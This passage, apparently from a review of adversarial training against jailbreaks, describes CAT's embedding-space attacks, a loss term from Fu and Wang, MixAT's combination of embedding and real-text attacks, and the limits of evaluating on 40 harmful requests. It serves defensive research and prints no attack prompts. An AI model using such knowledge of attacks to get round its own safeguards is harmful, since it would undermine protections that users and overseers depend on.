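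In the theory, the limit is lowest when the matrix that produces the embeddings stretches its inputs by similar amounts in every direction, so Fu and Wang added a term to CAT's loss that penalizes variation in these amounts. Across six language models and six attacks, they report a better balance between robustness and usefulness than with CAT alone.

*MixAT* (2025) instead combines embedding attacks with attacks on real text. It reports that training on either kind alone generalises less well to new attacks, and that the combination makes models significantly more robust than earlier methods. This fits the uneven results for rewriting, and it suggests using some of the time saved by embedding attacks to train on a smaller number of real prompts.

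Testing still requires searching for real prompts, which can take longer than training, so Xhonneux and colleagues used only 40 harmful requests per model. An attack that fails on all 40 could still have a true success rate as high as 7%, which would matter for a model that receives millions of requests.
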